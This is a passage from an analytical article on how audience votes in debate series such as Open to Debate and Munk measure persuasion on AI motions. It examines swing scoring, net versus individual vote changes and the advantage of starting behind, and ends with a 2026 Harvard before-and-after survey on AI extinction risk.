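| Will ChatGPT Do More Harm Than Good? (2023) | – | – | – |
| Chip controls and China (2025) | – | – | – |
| Humans or AI in wartime (2025) | – | – | – |
| Will AI Make Work Obsolete? (February 2026) | – | Yes 21%, no 62% | – |
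| Will the AI Bubble Burst? (April 2026) | – | – | – |
| **Moderated by others** | | | |
| Munk Debates: AI as an existential threat (2023) | For 67% | For about 64% | For −3 |
| The Free Press: Will the Truth Survive AI? (2025) | Yes 68% | – | – |

The side that began ahead seems to have lost ground in all five debates where the direction is known. The evidence is weakest for the Munk debate, because of the email vote, and for the Free Press debate, because the final shares were not published. In the 2018 debate, the leading side lost 2 points in the live vote but gained 1 in the second tally. Its share of decided votes fell in both, from 66 to 51 percent in the live vote and from 63 to 53 percent in the second tally.

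Audiences moved toward the worried side in the 2016, 2018 and Free Press debates, but that side began behind in all three. At Munk, the worried side began ahead and lost ground. The leading side also lost ground in the preschool debate, which was not about AI. A tendency for the leading side to lose ground therefore fits all five results, while the idea that audiences become more worried about AI when they hear it debated fits only three of the four debates about AI.

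The speakers may also explain some of this. Lanier began behind and won in both 2016 and 2025, so he may be persuasive. Keen's record is harder to attribute to talent, since he won from behind in 2016 and lost from ahead in 2018. However, he had also changed sides on AI between those debates.

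## What does a swing measure, and what do critics say is wrong with it?

A swing measures the net change in an audience's votes over one evening. It does not show how many people changed their minds, and it tends to favour the side that began with less support. Economists were complaining about this bias in 2009, three years after the series began.

### How far audiences usually move

In 2016 the producers gave the political scientist Lee Drutman the results of the 119 debates they had held since 2006. Drutman calculated each side's share of the decided votes and found that the winner's share rose by 10.3 percentage points on average. Some rise was inevitable because he measured every shift in the winner's direction, and one side would come out ahead each night even if audiences moved at random.

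The median shift was 15.3 points in debates on science and technology and 7.6 in debates on politics. Drutman suggests that audiences know least about science and technology, and that few of those motions have a party line to follow. The 2016 debate on trusting AI shifted its audience 24 points, about one and a half times the science and technology median. "Automation Will Crash Democracy" shifted its audience 15 points, almost exactly the median. The record shift was 46 points, for "Men Are Finished".

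Drutman also found that initially popular positions tend to lose support, especially on science and technology. On economics and politics, popular positions were about as likely to gain support as unpopular ones. So if most of an audience agrees with a claim about AI at the start, support is likely to fall, based on the series' record.

What the debaters do helps to predict the swing, though, so it is not just noise. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, analysed the transcripts of 108 debates from the series. They found about ten words per debate that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. The winners picked up more of their opponents' new words than the losers did. In a sample of 50 such words, the side that picked up the word challenged the original point in 26 cases and supported it in seven.

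A statistical model built on patterns like this picked the winner 63 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions based on how much each side talked were no better than guessing. Debaters who answer what their opponents have just said therefore seem more likely to win, as Keen did in 2016 after seizing on Hughes and Rothblatt's disagreement about jobs. But the side with the stronger case may also find it easier to answer its opponents.

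### How many people changed their minds?

Net movement is the change in the vote totals, after switches in opposite directions have cancelled out. Gross movement is the number of individuals who changed their vote. People often confuse the two. Open to Debate does so in its own format guide, which describes the 16-point rise in its globalisation example as 16 percent of the audience changing their minds.

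If the same people voted both times, at least 16 percent of them changed their vote. If 10 percent of the audience had left the winning side during the evening and 26 percent had joined it, the totals would be the same, but 36 percent would have changed their vote.

Dylan O'Connell's *Winning a Debate* collects the individual vote changes for 88 debates. In one of them, "Trigger Warning: Safe Spaces Are Dangerous", from June 2018, support for the motion fell from 57 to 56 percent and opposition rose from 25 to 35 percent. Those totals could have come from only a tenth of the audience changing their vote, but O'Connell's figures imply that about 43 percent did, including 26 percent who switched sides.

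Donvan's claim on WNYC that "up to a third" of an audience would change its mind is about gross movement, so only figures like these can test it. Open to Debate (2023) made a stronger claim when the series changed its name, announcing that 32 percent of the audience, on average, had changed their mind "from one side to the other". Individual changes are also available from the second tally for "Automation Will Crash Democracy" and for a debate that Donvan wrote about in Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern*.

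| Debate | Crossed from one side to the other | Changed their vote in any way |
|---|---|---|
| Western Democracy Is Threatening Suicide | 16% | at least 38% |
| Automation Will Crash Democracy | 22% | 47% |
| Trigger Warning: Safe Spaces Are Dangerous | 26% | about 43% |

If anything, Donvan's version understates the change, since more than a third of the audience changed their vote in each of the three debates. The stronger version looks wrong, because fewer than 32 percent crossed sides in each debate. The 32 percent figure makes much more sense if it includes people who began or ended undecided. But three debates can't establish an average, and O'Connell does not give one for all 88.

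### Winning by starting behind

The economist Robin Hanson noticed the advantage of starting behind after he debated Bryan Caplan, another economist. Caplan's position was a strong favourite with the audience before the debate and less of one afterwards. Hanson charted the results of the series' first 27 debates, and in *Why Refuse To Debate*, on Overcoming Bias, he reports that the less popular side almost always gained a lot. He guessed that a view seems more plausible when people hear it get half the time in a long, high-profile argument. He concluded that people whose side is currently favoured shouldn't agree to debate.

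A simpler explanation needs only arithmetic. Suppose that nobody is undecided, that shares F and A of the audience begin for and against the motion, and that the same proportion s of each side switches to the other. The side for the motion ends with

F − sF + sA = F − s(F − A)

so it loses s times its lead. If an audience begins 67 to 33 and 10 percent of each side switches, the larger side loses 6.7 points and gains 3.3. The result is about 64 to 36. Both sides were equally good at converting their opponents, but the less popular side wins because it had twice as many opponents to convert. Those happen to be almost exactly the Munk figures.

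The economist David Henderson made this point before a debate of his own, according to his comment on Econlib (2020). If he started two to one ahead, converted 8 percent of his opponent's supporters and lost 6 percent of his own, he would lose the debate even though he had been more persuasive.

Equal switching could also account for Natarajan's whole victory over Project Debater in 2019. His side began 66 points behind, so if 26 percent of each side had switched, that would produce his 17-point swing. The undecided share was 8 percent both times, so it doesn't affect the calculation. Twenty-six percent is a lot of switching for one short debate, but in the second tally for "Automation Will Crash Democracy", about 29 percent of those who began in favour and 30 percent of those who began against switched sides. Bremmer and Mounk did slightly better among the undecided, but most of their margin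 in that tally came from starting with fewer supporters.

Equal persuasion of both sides can't explain the result of the 2016 debate on trusting AI. The side for the motion went from 11 points behind to 29 points ahead, a change of 40 points. An even split of the undecided voters would not have changed the gap. If half of each side had switched, the two sides would have been level, a change of 11 points, and if everybody had switched, the change would have been 22. Hanson's explanation doesn't work either, because a pull towards an even split should not take one side past it, and Lanier and Keen, who argued for the motion, finished with 66 percent of the decided votes. They must have gained something from their arguments, their delivery or the confusing motion.

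O'Connell tested how often the advantage of starting behind changes the winner. Under his stricter rule, a side wins only if it converts a larger share of the undecided voters and a larger share of its opponents than the other side does. This rule reversed the official result in six of the 88 debates, and in all six the official loser had begun ahead. For example, the side for the trigger-warning motion converted 44 percent of its opponents and lost 26 percent of its own supporters to them. It also won 39 percent of the undecided voters to the other side's 33 percent, but officially lost the debate by 11 points.

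Six reversals in 88 debates is not many, and O'Connell thinks the existing rule is defensible. He saw no obvious bias when a position started with between 20 and 50 percent support, as most do. The problem is at the extremes, where the side for the motion lost six of the seven debates it started with at least 60 percent. His own rule has the opposite fault, because it nearly always gives the win to a side that starts with at least half the audience.

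Caplan, Hanson's opponent, went further in Econlib (2020), writing after he had won a different debate. He called the voting system "deeply flawed" and argued that a debater whose position nobody holds at first cannot lose. That is true only if nobody is undecided. If an audience began with nobody in favour, 60 percent against and 40 percent undecided, and ended with 5 percent in favour and 95 percent against, the side in favour would lose, because it would have gained 5 points and its opponents 35.

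Caplan's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the most effective arguments are ones the audience has rarely heard, can grasp at once and finds attractive on the surface. Lanier's point about the unpaid translators behind machine translation fits that description rather well, but it is also a good argument. The vote doesn't show whether the audience was persuaded by a good argument that was new to them or by one that merely sounded good.

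One reader of Overcoming Bias defended the unpopular side's gains, suggesting that a position that deserves 90 percent support should convince nine people for every one the other side convinces. On this view, a popular position that loses ground in a fair debate had more support than its arguments justified. This may be true of some positions, but in the trigger-warning debate, one side lost ground even though it converted a larger share of its opponents than the other side did.

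### Were the undecided really undecided?

Alex Tabarrok, another economist, considered equal switching in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009) and rejected it as the main explanation. He argued that if opinion worked this way, every dispute would drift towards 50–50, whereas people mostly reach a consensus, for example that the moon is not made of blue cheese. This objection isn't very strong, because opposing views get equal time in a debate but usually don't outside one.

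Tabarrok's own explanation was that the undecided voters were lying. In a debate on whether it is wrong to pay for sex, 30 percent of the audience said at the start that they were undecided. He doubted that so many people had no view on prostitution, and doubted even more that people still undecided after years of argument would mostly make up their minds that evening. A commenter on Overcoming Bias added that people with unpopular views may be more likely to hide them at first. If so, part of the less popular side's gain comes from people revealing what they already thought.

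"Lying" may be too harsh a word, since people may feel they should keep an open mind until they have heard the arguments. The charge is also less convincing for the 2016 AI debate, where 29 percent began undecided on a much less familiar question. The woman sitting next to the VICE reporter said she hadn't decided because she didn't know much about it.

Other voters may misreport their views to help their side. At the Soho Forum, a New York debate series with the same scoring rule, the side against one motion published a message proposing that its supporters do this. The forum's director, Epstein, says in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that only a handful of people read the message. That side won by 2.43 points, and he labelled the result "open to question". He expects tactical voters on the two sides to cancel out, and he treats any margin under five points as a dead heat,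 which covers 14 of the forum's first 60 debates. The margins in Donvan's AI-related debates were far larger, at 40 points in 2016, 22 in 2018 and 34 in 2019, so reversing them would take a lot of tactical voting on one side.

### Who votes, and when

Some people vote only once, because they arrive late or leave early. If supporters of one side are more likely to leave early, the totals change without anyone changing their mind. The Soho Forum's app rejects these single votes. The two tallies for "Automation Will Crash Democracy" suggest that single votes can affect the result, since the winning margin was 22 points in the live totals and 14 in the tally that tracked individuals.

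The audience also chooses to attend, as Drutman acknowledges. The scoring rule partly corrects for this by comparing the audience's final vote with its own earlier vote, so an unrepresentative audience that starts out leaning heavily one way does not distort the swing for that reason alone. But people also differ in how firmly they hold their views. A commenter on Caplan's article pointed out that in a mostly libertarian audience, supporters of immigration are probably surer of their position than opponents, and therefore harder to move. The commenter suggested also asking people how confident they are.

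The final vote comes minutes after the closing statements. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias thought an evenly matched debate leaves people confused, so they vote for the side whose arguments they remember best. Asking them again after a week or a month would be the remedy. Donvan came close to agreeing when he told WNYC, about a debate on gene editing, that "what you really need is time to think" about the arguments. None of the AI debates has a published follow-up vote, so nobody knows how much of the 2016 swing lasted until the end of that March.

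Donvan and Rosenkranz answer most of these criticisms by saying that converting people isn't the goal. Rosenkranz told Drutman that he often meets people who voted the same way twice but were surprised to find the other side's arguments respectable. "For us, that's a victory," he wrote. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Noam Slonim, who led the work on Project Debater, calls the vote a reasonable measure of who won, even though his machine had lost by it.

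Rosenkranz's answer is a good reason to hold debates, but it makes the swing less useful as a measure of their success. The swing leaves out people who gain new respect for the other side but vote as before, and it fully counts anyone who changes their vote because a debater was funny.

### A better survey, at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, attendees at a Harvard University book talk answered the same questions before and after hearing that AI could cause human extinction. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. One counterargument was that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

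*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of the 89 people who completed both, so those who answered only once don't distort the comparison. People estimated a probability instead of choosing a side. They picked one of seven ranges for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence and how much they had already heard about the subject.

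Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, because each range counts as its midpoint and the middle answer moved up one range. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

People who had heard less about the subject moved more:

| Had heard about AI extinction risk | People | Raised estimate | Same range | Lowered estimate |
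|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

This fits Drutman's suggestion that audiences move most on subjects they know least about. The groups began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers moved further. The two experts who became less worried are too few to show a trend.

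The survey still has serious limits. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and nobody on stage was trying to win for the other side. People who had just heard him may have felt some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of 50 percent before the talk, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. The second survey came straight after the event, so, like Donvan's final votes, it doesn't show whether opinions lasted.

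The Munk audience also began fairly worried about AI, but its support for the existential-threat resolution fell slightly, while the Harvard audience's estimates rose. One difference between the events is that LeCun and Mitchell had equal time to argue against the resolution at Munk. The results are what we would expect if Hanson's explanation is right, but the comparison is only suggestive because the events took place almost three years apart and their audiences answered different questions.
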